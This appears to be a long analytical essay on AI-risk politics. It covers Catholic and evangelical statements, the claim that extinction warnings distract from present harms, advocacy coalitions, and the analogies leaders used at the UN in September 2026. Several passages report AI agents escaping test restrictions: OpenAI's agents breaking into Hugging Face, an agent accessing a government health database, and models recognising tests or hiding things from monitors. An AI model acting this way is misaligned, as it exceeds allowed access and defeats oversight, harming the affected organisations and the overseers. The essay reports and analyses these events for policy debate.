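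Benanti claims that AI systems can never have rights. Another commenter objected that this condemns them in advance to permanent servitude. Benanti replies, in effect, that only beings capable of duties and moral reflection have rights. But babies have rights and no duties, so he would need to add that rights depend on the kind of being one is, which is the point in dispute. People can want a working off switch without settling this question.

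Religious leaders' version of the warning improves on the original by making it clearer that people are responsible for what their machines do. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson complained that the UN's scientific panel wrote about AI agents in a way that hid the company responsible. The Vatican quotes the philosopher Nicholas Berdyaev, who thought it "unworthy to transfer responsibility from man to a machine". Benanti adds that developers must not hide behind the complexity of their inventions. A congregation that heard a sermon along these lines would understand that people had built something they could not control and were to blame for it.

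### Who brings the parties together

The Future of Life Institute helped publicize the evangelical letter. Its staff passed the letter to journalists, according to Perrigo, and the institute hosts the text. On the day the letter was released, the institute's president, Max Tegmark, sat on a panel with Moore at the Catholic University of America. Will Jones, who runs the institute's work with religions, moderated.

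The institute had been making a similar argument to Catholics. At a Vatican forum in October 2024, Tegmark urged the Church to distinguish clearly between AI tools that help humanity and the pursuit of a "digital god" that people could lose control of. Moore and Rodriguez made much the same distinction seven months later. In September 2025 Benanti led a Vatican workshop with Tegmark, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, which produced an appeal to Leo for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The Rome statement followed within six weeks. It sets the same two tests as Benanti's article, that superintelligence be controllable and that the public want it. The agreement probably reflects shared conversations, so these texts don't show that separate religious traditions reached the same conclusion independently.

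This adds to a suspicion that campaigners are borrowing religious authority to make a contested forecast sound like moral teaching. But the religious leaders departed from the campaigners' position on several points, and evidently accepted only what they found convincing. The institute called for a pause in 2023, yet the evangelicals asked for acceleration. Three months after Tegmark's visit, the Vatican ranked misuse above existential risk. Leo, who had received an appeal for a prohibition, told his audience not to fear AI when he presented his encyclical.

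There is less evidence that the concern at the Nairobi meeting was independent. The Future of Life Institute writes that it supplied "support and expertise", and Jones led sessions on the race to AGI. If the 25 bishops learned about AGI mainly from him, an outsider learns little more from their concern than from the institute's own. The institute is open about this work and lists its events. It also argues, fairly, that a small and unrepresentative group is making decisions that affect billions of believers. But a church that wants to form its own view could invite other speakers, such as someone who regards AI as a normal technology and someone who works with people AI has already harmed.

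Companies have also sought out religious leaders. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke at the launch of the encyclical. Fortune (2026) called him a curious choice because he is a self-declared atheist and a billionaire. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic co-founder Christopher Olah’s remarks at Pope Leo’s event* (2026) found it unclear why no other AI company had the same opportunity. In *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"*, Olah (2026) admitted that every leading developer, including Anthropic, works under pressures that can conflict with doing the right thing. He asked for informed critics and "moral voices that the incentives cannot bend", and said that Anthropic had talked with leaders across faith and cultural traditions.

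He then named three questions on which he thought the Church was most needed: how to share AI's gains with the global poor, what it means for people and families to flourish, and what AI models are. He did not include loss of control, perhaps because he thought it a technical matter, although he had just told his audience that the questions AI raises are too big for computer scientists. On the third question, he said his team finds internal states in models that "functionally mirror" joy, fear and grief, and he asked for continuing discernment about what that means. Benanti, who says that AI systems must always remain legal objects, regards at least part of that question as settled.

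Anthropic gained a place beside the Pope, and the Vatican gained a public admission from Anthropic, which it can quote back to the company, that good intentions inside AI companies are not enough. Anthropic did not create the Vatican's relationship with Silicon Valley, as the two had been talking for nearly a decade through the Minerva Dialogues. Leo is willing to criticise an AI executive. On the flight from France, he was sceptical of new guardrails from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, because Huang opposes government limits. But Anthropic was calling for a slowdown at the time, so that remark does not show whether the Pope would say something Anthropic did not want to hear.

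### Trusting God and keeping watch

Some believers may object that a Christian should trust God and not fear a machine. Moore and Rodriguez came close to this view when they told Trump that he led the world "by Divine Providence to also guide AI". The Vatican replies by quoting John Paul II, who said that people can turn the world into a garden or "reduce it to a pile of rubble". Catholics who accept this cannot count on God to prevent a catastrophe that people cause, whether with AI or with nuclear weapons.

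Leo XIV conceded in May that the Church has no technical answers and does not want to displace those with expertise. That is a reason to look elsewhere for the probability of extinction, but a pope or a pastor can still judge whether a company may take a risk with other people's lives, since engineers have no special training in that question either.

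## Do warnings of extinction draw attention from harms already happening?

Many people who study or fight the harms AI causes today, such as biased decisions, surveillance and the growing power of a few companies, argue that warnings of extinction or other future catastrophes draw attention or resources away from those harms. This claim is called the distraction hypothesis. In 2016, years before ChatGPT, the researchers Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo argued that misguided fears about AI could send resources in unproductive directions. In June 2023, a month after the Center for AI Safety published its extinction statement, the editors of *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* cites this line as an example of the critics' view.

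The argument returned in September 2026, along with the warnings. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru accuses executives of marketing their products as "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" when they should be discussing "faulty, unreliable systems". She thinks they want to regulate themselves to avoid liability under existing laws. Goodman (2026) reports in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* that several of the executives had signed voluntary safety standards at the White House two days earlier.

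Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, calls existential risk a "highly convenient" subject for the executives whether or not they mean what they say, and points out that they raised it just as opposition to data centres and bans on AI in classrooms were spreading. Proof that the warnings are sincere would not refute her version of the hypothesis, because a sincere warning can distract people just as well. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, thinks that constant talk of the end of the world has made matters worse, but he doesn't call the warnings a trick either. He defends Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic, against personal attacks and accepts part of what Coxon said.

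Other critics say the neglected harm is concentrated power. According to *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), Meredith Whittaker, who runs the messaging service Signal, and Shoshana Zuboff, a scholar of surveillance, believe that stories of an imminent machine takeover keep regulators from looking at how much economic and computing power a few firms already hold. In *Artificial Power*, an AI Now Institute report, Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) tell opponents of corporate consolidation and economic injustice that they will lose unless they take on the AI industry. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* adds a complaint from poorer countries that people in wealthy countries try to reduce future suffering while remaining ignorant of present suffering.

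The hypothesis combines a claim about individuals with a claim about institutions. Someone who reads about extinction may come to care less about biased hiring software. A government, newsroom or foundation may spend time or money on extinction that it would otherwise have spent on that problem. Either could happen without the other. For example, ministers can move money to preventing extinction while voters still worry about their jobs.

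### What the headline experiments found

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings of extinction draw individuals' attention from harms already happening. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports three online experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered all three, recording their hypotheses in advance so that they could not choose them to fit the results.

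Hoes and Gilardi divided participants into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about harms AI does to society now, a third read about AI's benefits, and the control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in topic but not in tone. They then asked participants how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how significant it would be if it happened.

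The headlines about extinction raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about present harms. In the February experiment, they raised the belief that AI could cause such harms by 0.18 points, though the evidence for this was weaker in June. Regardless of what they had read, people thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than catastrophic ones, and more likely to cause them.

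One result pointed towards distraction. In May, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, so a few false ones were likely to look true by chance. After they corrected for this, the result narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold (P = 0.051). In June, they asked a larger sample the same question and found a rise of 0.11 points, which could easily be chance. The June figures imply that the true effect was probably between a fall of about 0.2 points and a rise of about 0.4, so a small distraction effect is still possible, but one as large as May's is unlikely.

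Oddly, people rated catastrophic outcomes as about as significant, if they happened, as present harms or benefits. Few people can think that the end of humanity would matter no more than a biased loan decision, so some were probably reporting their general concern about AI instead of answering the question. The scales also let people rate everything as serious, so they may miss distraction, which occurs when attention to one risk reduces attention to another. Hoes and Gilardi did make people choose in their earlier experiments by asking them to rank the risks, but their published conclusion rests on the separate ratings.

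The participants were volunteers from the Prolific survey pool who read five headlines once and answered straight away. A year of front pages might affect people differently. Hoes concluded cautiously, in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further, saying her experiments show that the distraction claim "simply is not true". The experiments are good evidence against the claim about individuals, but they did not test how a ministry divides its staff.

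### Agendas, money and rules

Survey respondents can worry more about extinction without worrying less about other harms, but a parliamentary committee has only so many days for hearings. If a regulator with 40 inspectors moves 15 of them from biased lending to rogue agents, borrowers lose protection, however worried the public remains about bias. But alarm about extinction can also lead to more inspectors overall. If the legislature hires 15 new inspectors for rogue agents, borrowers lose nothing unless it would otherwise have hired those 15 for lending. It is therefore hard to test whether the warnings divert institutions from present harms, because we can't observe what those institutions would have done without them.

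Kayser-Bril (2026) makes the institutional case in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a European rights group. He argues that AI executives respond to evidence of harm by talking about what their products might do one day, much as tobacco companies responded by calling for more research. He notes that official papers such as an American one from 2016 and a European one from 2021 did not list societal collapse among the risks of AI. By September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, was repeating the extinction statement. In the same speech she praised voluntary rules that companies had designed in the United States, and within months, he writes, she was pushing to weaken much of the EU's AI Act.

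Kayser-Bril attributes the extinction statement to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, but a non-profit organised it and many academics signed it, so it is poor evidence of an industry plan. He also doubts that there was a secret meeting. The law's history does not fit his account well either. In December 2023, three months after von der Leyen's speech, negotiators agreed on an Act with strict rules for AI in hiring, credit and policing. Concern about extreme risks added duties for developers of the most powerful general-purpose models without removing the parts of the law that rights groups cared about most, though those groups objected to its exemptions for the police.

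Later events fit his argument better. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the rules on hiring, credit and policing, but left the duties concerning the most powerful models broadly on schedule. We would expect this if concern about extinction were drawing attention from discrimination. However, the Commission said that technical standards were not ready, and companies had been complaining about the cost of the rules. Either could explain the delay even if warnings of extinction had no influence.

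In a more direct example, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and said the institute would focus on the most serious risks, not on bias or freedom of speech. This explicitly set aside bias, a present harm. But the government had set up the institute in 2023 mainly to study the most advanced models, and other British regulators already dealt with discrimination. The institute's new brief also included fraud and child sexual abuse, which are also present harms. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that an earlier House of Lords inquiry, by contrast, called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from nearer dangers such as cyberattacks and disinformation, though it did not rule catastrophe out.

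Extreme risk was prominent at international summits only briefly. Governments met at Bletchley Park in November 2023 for an "AI Safety Summit", but they called the 2025 meeting in Paris an "AI Action Summit" and the 2026 meeting in New Delhi an "AI Impact Summit". Bias did not replace extinction at the top of the agenda. In Paris, the French president promoted €109 billion of planned investment in AI. Researchers who fear extinction and researchers who fear discrimination were both competing with governments' wish to attract business, which has probably drawn more attention away from each group's concerns than the other group has.

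There is little evidence on whether warnings of extinction reduce funding for work on present harms. As the Bletchley summit opened, the US vice-president, Kamala Harris, announced that ten foundations had committed more than $200 million to AI work on behalf of workers, consumers and marginalised communities. So some donors supported such work while alarm about extinction was high, but they might have given more if there had been less alarm. A proper test would track the same foundations for several years to see whether their grants for research on bias or labour fell when their grants for research on catastrophe rose.

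*Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) cites an analysis of 30 years of *New York Times* coverage in which both fear of losing control of AI and hope for its use in healthcare grew. Both themes can grow when a newspaper prints more about AI overall. There is less room on any single day, and the airtime that the television presenter Anderson Cooper gave to Coxon one evening could not also go to a tenant rejected by an algorithm.

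*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) weighs evidence of this kind and finds the distraction claim "largely unsupported", because attention to immediate concerns has held steady or grown alongside talk of extinction. This does not quite refute the claim, since attention to present harms might have grown faster without the competition. But it shifts the burden of proof to the critics, who need an example of a rule, grant or inquiry that an institution dropped because of warnings about extinction. The British institute's change of brief is the nearest example they have.

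In September 2026, Lennard feared that talk of doom would divert attention from data centres. The midterm elections seven weeks later provided a rough test, because they followed the most intense coverage the risk of extinction had ever received. AI Now Institute's *Press Archives* lists a discussion of the results titled "Americans vote down data centers, AI and oligarchy". The warnings evidently did not distract opponents of data centres from their grievances.

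### Who signs together, and who stays away

Campaigners are less neatly divided between extinction and present harms than the argument suggests. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". According to the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be developed safely and controllably, and strong public support for developing it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000 signatures, including those of five Nobel laureates, and called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. The Future of Life Institute later listed 134,015 signatures.

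Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) names Prince Harry, the rapper will.i.am and Steve Bannon, a former aide to President Trump, among the petition's signatories, and Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) adds Hinton and a co-founder of Apple. They could all sign because the petition gives no reason for the ban, so a signatory could have in mind extinction, unemployment or the power of Silicon Valley. The 2023 extinction statement, by contrast, named a danger but proposed no policy.

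The heads of the leading American AI companies had signed or ignored the 2023 statement without consequence, but none of them signed the new one, which called for a ban that would have stopped what they were trying to build. *Which side of the AI safety community are you in* argues that the new statement usefully separates people who think somebody will build superintelligence anyway and want to get there first from people who oppose the race, whereas the old one had grouped them together. It adds that taking money from AI companies does not reliably predict which camp someone is in.

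People who fear extinction may also refuse to sign a text because of how opponents will use it. The blogger thezvi writes in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that he declined to sign the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, but was glad at the time that it existed. He now considers that a mistake, because for years critics used the letter to mock anyone who raised the danger, including people who had never wanted a pause.

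Critics like Gebru have a different reason to stay away. If superintelligence is mainly a sales pitch, a campaign to prohibit it helps the companies selling it by treating it as real. An organisation's absence from a list does not prove that it refused, and some organisations hold more than one view. Seven months before Kayser-Bril called existential risk an industry strategy, his employer, AlgorithmWatch, published *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), which takes long-term risks seriously but rejects artificial general intelligence as the sole focus of debate. A reader could agree with both, since a risk can be real and also useful to the companies that talk about it.

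Some opponents of corporate power see the danger of AI as another reason to oppose that power. Torres (2026), in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, accuses AI companies of deploying extremely dangerous technologies without the people's consent. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* leaves open whether AI will cause extinction and asks why private companies should have so much power over the future. Both arguments are close to the Statement's demand for public support, but they are based on democratic principle and don't depend on a forecast.

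Organisations joined individuals in a broader coalition in March 2026. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) displays the logos of about 40 endorsers. They include the American Federation of Teachers, the technology institute of the AFL-CIO (the largest American union federation) and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, whose members object to software that copies voices and faces. The list also includes the child-safety groups Parents RISE! and the Heat Initiative, the consumer group Public Citizen and the Center for Countering Digital Hate. PauseAI and ControlAI, which campaign on extinction, also endorsed it. The summary by the Future of Life Institute, another endorser, does not mention extinction. It describes the declaration as a choice between replacing people in ever more roles and using trustworthy AI to strengthen communities.

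AI Now is not among the logos. Its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, was one of ten experts whom *Wired* asked about the dangers of AI in November 2026. According to the institute, she separated real safety concerns from "unsubstantiated extinction claims" and pointed to established methods of risk assessment. The institute's press list also includes a report on a People's AI Assembly that October, where the crowd cheered Lina Khan, formerly the chief American antitrust official, and listened to the writers Arundhati Roy, Karen Hao and Naomi Klein. The Future of Life Institute lists a Pro-Human Assembly among its own recent projects. The two movements want to restrain many of the same companies, but they disagree about whom to invite and about "who will get to define the danger", in the words of the headline on the People's AI Assembly report.

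A family can oppose a data centre because of noise, polluted water or a higher electricity bill without accepting either movement's theory or having any opinion about superintelligence. Groups that want a pause may welcome such opponents, because companies need enormous computing power to train frontier models. But a company turned away by one county may build in the next, so local victories slow AI development only if there are enough of them to leave companies short of sites.

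### Recruiting people through everyday harms

In tests, messages about extinction were less effective at getting people to act than messages about jobs, children or the environment. Campaign groups that fear extinction therefore have a reason to talk about something else first, and some already do. The Seismic Foundation, whose staff helped run the American test, endorsed the Pro-Human declaration, and the Future of Life Institute has a campaign called Protect What's Human.

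This approach can probably recruit people who would never join a march about extinction. A teachers' union brings members, money and lobbying experience that a small protest group can't quickly acquire. But the union's members may not go on to support measures against loss of control, and nobody has published figures on how many do.

The larger difficulty is that a coalition tends to win what most of its members want. The table compares some rules such a coalition might seek with the clearest case so far of agents escaping their restrictions.

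| Possible rule | Present harm it addresses | Would it have applied to OpenAI's agents in July 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Age limits for chatbots | harm to children | no, since the public was not using them |
| Notice or compensation before layoffs | lost jobs | no |
| Consent before copying a performer | unpaid use of voices and faces | no |
| Local power to refuse data centres | water, noise and electricity bills | only if OpenAI had less computing power as a result |
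| Independent audits | biased or unreliable products | only if auditors examined internal tests |
| Compulsory incident reports | failures that companies keep quiet | only if the duty covered internal tests |
| Liability for damage | victims without compensation | yes, but after the break-in |

The rules most likely to attract parents, actors and workers would have done nothing about the attack on Hugging Face. They may still be good rules, but anyone who supports them as a step towards preventing extinction needs to explain the next step, because legislators who have just passed a law on chatbots and children may feel they have dealt with AI. Companies could also divide the coalition by accepting age limits in return for parents ending their opposition, and then fight the remaining groups without the parents involved.

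Supporters may also feel misled. Suppose a teacher signs a declaration because her pupils have stopped writing their own essays, and six months later a campaigner cites her signature in a hearing as support for a ban on superintelligence. She might agree with the ban, but if nobody asked her, she has a fair complaint and will be harder to recruit next time, even for a cause she believes in. Using her signature this way would also strengthen the suspicion that warnings about AI conceal another purpose, this time on the campaigners' side.

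The Pro-Human declaration avoids the worst of this by displaying PauseAI and ControlAI beside the unions, so a member can see who her allies are. Campaigners need not lose much support by being candid. The script that did well in the Engagious focus groups started with everyday harms but covered catastrophic ones before making any request of listeners. A campaigner could check whether people would still be willing to sign if they knew what the organisers most wanted.

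### Rules that serve both causes

People on both sides reply that the choice between addressing present harms and preventing extinction is partly false. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that harms from existing AI systems can magnify other threats to humanity. For example, governments that cannot tell real videos from fabricated ones may handle a nuclear crisis worse, so work against fabricated videos would also reduce an existential risk. The paper calls itself a first step and does not estimate how large such effects are, so it gives the two groups a reason to talk but is little help in deciding how to divide a budget.

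Audits, liability and incident reporting have more practical appeal because each would address both present harms and loss of control. Gebru wants companies held responsible for their products under existing laws. If a court made a chatbot company pay damages to a bereaved family, AI developers would also have reason to expect to pay when an agent breaks into someone's servers. A system for reporting wrongful benefit refusals needs much the same staff, forms and legal powers as one for reporting AI escapes from test environments. Independent auditors would give rights groups evidence of bias and safety researchers evidence of deception. Companies currently decide for themselves how much of this evidence to publish.

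These rules serve both causes only if legislators write them to. An auditor who can test a lending model for racial bias won't necessarily know how to tell whether an agent is hiding something from its monitors, so an office that can afford only one kind of expert will still have to choose. The scope of a law matters even more. California's law on catastrophic risk applies only to developers of very large models, so it doesn't cover a small program that wrongly accuses people of benefit fraud, however many families the program ruins. A law that applies only to particular uses, such as hiring or credit, would miss a powerful model that its developer is still testing. A bill meant to cover both would need two triggers, one for what a system can do and one for how it is used.

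## Which comparisons carry the warning across parties and countries, and where do they fail?

A legislator who has to explain such a bill will probably compare AI with something her audience already knows. Her choice matters because a comparison tends to suggest a remedy, such as treaties and inspectors if AI is like a nuclear weapon, or safety certificates if it is like an aeroplane. World leaders used several comparisons at the UN General Assembly's annual debate in New York in September 2026, where 128 of the 194 speeches mentioned AI. Four years earlier only five delegations had raised it, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

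The table lists six comparisons. The column on audiences is a judgement, because none of the message tests described earlier compared these six with one another.

| Comparison | Claim about AI | Remedy | Likely audience | Where the likeness breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | it could kill millions | treaties, inspections, hotlines | diplomats, armed forces | people can copy software |
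| Pandemics | one failure can spread everywhere | early reporting, containment | health officials | a virus has no goal |
| Climate change | a few create a risk that all bear | global agreement, help for poor countries | the left, small states | experts disagree about the worst outcome |
| Aviation safety | testing can make a useful machine safe | licences, accident investigation | engineers, businesses, doubters | aircraft do not recognise a test |
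| National security | an enemy could use it | secrecy, export controls, more speed | conservatives, defence ministries | a country can lose control of its own AI |
| Science fiction | machines may turn on people | an off switch, or none | nearly everyone | the danger needs no robots or malice |

### Bombs, viruses, aeroplanes and robots

The nuclear comparison comes naturally at the UN, which was founded in 1945, the year the atomic bomb was first used. According to the Stimson Center, an American think tank, South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, told a Security Council debate in September 2025 that managing nuclear weapons had been the organisation's central concern at its founding. The UN transcript of that meeting shows Secretary-General António Guterres citing nuclear arms control and aviation safety as precedents. Inspectors can keep track of nuclear weapons partly because making them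 takes rare material and large plants. Training a frontier model also takes a large facility, full of specialised chips, so inspectors could in principle find out who is doing it. But they would have little to track once somebody had copied the finished model.

The comparison with nuclear weapons also misdescribes what governments would give up. A government values its nuclear weapons because it controls when they are used, and its rivals fear them for the same reason. An AI system that escapes its developers' control is useful to neither side. Rival governments should therefore find it easier to agree on preventing such escapes than on scrapping warheads, but a defence minister who hears that AI is like the bomb may conclude that his country needs AI too.

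Yoshua Bengio came close to comparing AI to a pandemic in September 2026, when he warned the Security Council of a danger that "none can contain alone", as quoted in The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). The comparison is a good argument for reporting incidents early, since a health ministry that hides an outbreak endangers its neighbours. But listeners can easily mistake a warning that an AI system could spread between computers for a warning that AI might help a terrorist make a virus. People who resented the lockdowns of 2020 may also suspect that the speaker wants new ones.

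The comparison with aviation probably meets the least opposition, because people can want safe aeroplanes without believing that AI could cause extinction. Aviation also shows that countries can share rules without a world government. They agree on standards through the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency that grew out of a 1944 conference in Chicago, and each country's own regulator enforces them. However, regulators made flying safe partly by learning from crashes, and nobody would survive an extinction to learn from it. An aircraft also flies the same way whether or not an inspector is on board, whereas AI models often recognise when someone is testing them.

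Opponents of the warning most readily compare it to science fiction. On 14 September President Trump called himself the "Hoax Buster" and mocked the idea that "Robots will be marching into our Cities", according to RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026). OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face without any robots, so he was answering a film plot rather than the researchers' argument. News coverage reinforced the comparison. Bangor Daily News' *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (2026) carried an Associated Press story about visions "straight out of comic books". Euronews' *Killer robots or super intelligence?* (2026) reported Guterres's warning against letting machines make life-and-death decisions. His warning is mainly about weapons people choose to build, but a reader of either headline could confuse that danger with an AI system that escapes.

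### Climate change, for and against

Guterres and Trump both compared AI with climate change that week and drew opposite conclusions. Guterres called for "responsible pacing" of AI and had named runaway AI, the climate crisis and deepening inequality as existential threats. He said developing countries should have an equal voice on both AI and climate, and he wanted coordinated action instead of separate national responses, according to Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026).

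Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September that "the very same people" who had predicted death from global warming within 12 years were now saying that AI would kill everyone (The New Indian Express, *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI*, 2026). He added that his country "totally rejects" what he called a "globalist scheme" for controlling AI.

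It is fair to doubt a forecaster with a bad record, but Trump chose a poor example. The 12-year figure comes from a 2018 report by the UN's climate panel, which found that limiting warming to 1.5°C would require cutting carbon dioxide emissions by about 45% by 2030. The panel did not predict that everybody would die. The best-known warnings about AI also come from different people, computer scientists and the heads of AI companies. Kovac (2026) also points out in *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address* that Trump's description of climate change as a hoax is false.

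People who fear AI should still be careful about claiming the authority of climate science. Scientists can measure warming and overwhelmingly agree on its cause, but they disagree about the risk of extinction from AI, and the UN's scientific panel on AI found no reliable estimate of its likelihood. An agreement on AI could also work with far fewer participants than one on climate, because only a handful of companies train frontier models, while billions of people burn fossil fuels. And the comparison is likely to put off the American conservatives whom campaigners most need to persuade. Trump had dismissed climate warnings for years, which made it easy for him to dismiss the warnings about AI in a sentence.

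### The Security Council, 23 September

The next day the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*. France, which called the meeting, had to explain why AI belonged before a body that deals with international peace and security. It argued that AI makes dangerous expertise in hacking, biology and chemistry easier to obtain. This national security comparison starts from misuse. The same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed an example closer to loss of control, in which an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics.

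Bengio told the ambassadors that AI agents had done things over the summer that "would be crimes if committed by a human". He rejected the companies' excuse that they are trapped in a race, calling the race "the product of choices". Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that he asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them. Sam Altman of OpenAI said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that people can align them, monitor them and keep them safe. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with ways for states to verify one another's claims.

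尚 and 谭 (2026) reported in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* that the permanent members of the Council replied very differently. France's foreign minister said that AI's capabilities must not grow faster than people's ability to understand and control them, and wanted a global mechanism within the UN. Britain's foreign secretary argued that countries can enjoy AI's full benefits only once regulation is in place. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that rapid progress was no reason to pause. Russia's representative agreed that people must control AI, but wanted each state to decide how. Russia thus shared the stated aim of those giving the warning, but also much of the American objection to a central authority.

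China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for better supervision, emergency response and cross-border cooperation on AI's risks, and said that people must always make the final decision over its military uses. But he spent as much time on access to AI. According to Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026), he attacked exclusive "small circles" in technology and said that AI should not become a game for rich countries and rich people. He seems to have had American restrictions and alliances in mind. In November he told the Council that governments should avoid "overstretching the concept of national security", as Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026) reported.

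China is therefore not opposed to international oversight within the UN, as The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) put it, but that does not mean it wants to slow AI development. Xinhua's account of Fu's September speech contains no call for slower development, and the UN suits China, which has a veto in the Security Council. At home, the Chinese government does warn about the dangers of AI. *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting* (Zhang, 2026) reports that it published a new version of its AI safety framework on 14 September, the day of Trump's "Hoax Buster" posts. Neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot is among the four guest speakers that 尚 and 谭 list.

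The American answer was almost the same as a year earlier, although the Hugging Face break-in had happened in between. In September 2025 Kratsios told the Council that "we totally reject" efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. In 2026 he said that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". His position evidently depends more on who makes the rules than on how dangerous AI has become, so a more frightening comparison would probably not have changed it.

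### Countries that fear being left out

Many developing countries saw the calls for a slowdown as a threat to their own plans. Pakistan's foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, took the calls seriously but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping" (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*). Nigeria's vice-president was blunter: "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." At the Council, the Democratic Republic of Congo's foreign minister said that poorer countries could not be "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere", and her prime minister linked AI to the cobalt the country supplies.

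The nuclear comparison has a history that Western speakers may forget. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allows five countries to keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to all other members, and Pakistan and India built theirs without joining it. A Pakistani minister who hears that AI needs a similar treaty may expect it to let a few countries keep the best models and deny them to the rest. In return, though, the nuclear treaty recognises every member's right to peaceful nuclear energy. Fu used similar language in November when he defended every country's right to use technology for peaceful purposes. A campaigner who wants Pakistan or Nigeria to vote for limits on frontier AI should probably also offer them access to safer models.

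Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, asked for "rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape", a request that does not depend on any comparison. Such rules could limit frontier AI strictly or not at all. Finland and Norway had launched a more specific appeal on 21 September for testing before release, independent evaluation, common standards and perhaps an international institution. Norway's government counted 22 leaders in support, but neither the United States nor China signed.

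### The race can justify speed or a treaty

Trump told the General Assembly that whoever masters AI first wins. China's state security minister had just called AI "the main battleground for global technological competition" and singled out the hacking abilities of American models. Each government could cite the other as a reason to hurry. The rivalry can also justify a treaty, and whether people prefer to hurry or to negotiate depends largely on how dangerous they think AI is.

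Suppose winning the race is worth 10 to a country and losing is worth −10. If both countries race, each has an even chance of winning, so the average is 0. If both slow down, neither gains or loses. A catastrophe would be worth −200 to each. The table shows the average result for one country under three beliefs about the danger. All the numbers are invented.

| Chance of catastrophe if one races / both race | It races, rival slows | Both slow | Both race | It slows, rival races |
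|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% / 0% | 10 | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| 3% / 6% | 4 | 0 | −12 | −16 |
| 6% / 10% | −2 | 0 | −20 | −22 |

If there is no danger, each country does better by racing no matter what its rival does, and a treaty would gain them nothing on average. Someone who thinks the danger is a hoax is therefore consistent in rejecting a treaty. If the danger is moderate, the countries are in the same prisoner's dilemma as the companies: both end up at −12 when they could have had 0, so they need a treaty with penalties for cheating. If the danger is greater, a country does better by slowing down as long as its rival has slowed too. It mainly needs proof that the rival has slowed, which is why Amodei's proposal for verification matters.

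A country that is confident of winning gains less from a treaty than these numbers indicate. The United States may be that confident because it has most of the world's AI supercomputing power, but its lead also lets it slow down a little without falling behind.

Rivals can also agree on small things while they race. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, during the nuclear arms race. Roytburg (2026), in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, noted that Trump was due to meet President Xi Jinping within days of his speech. The Center on International Cooperation reports a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents. Such a deal fits the fear of an accident much better than the claim that the whole danger is a hoax.

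### The case for going faster

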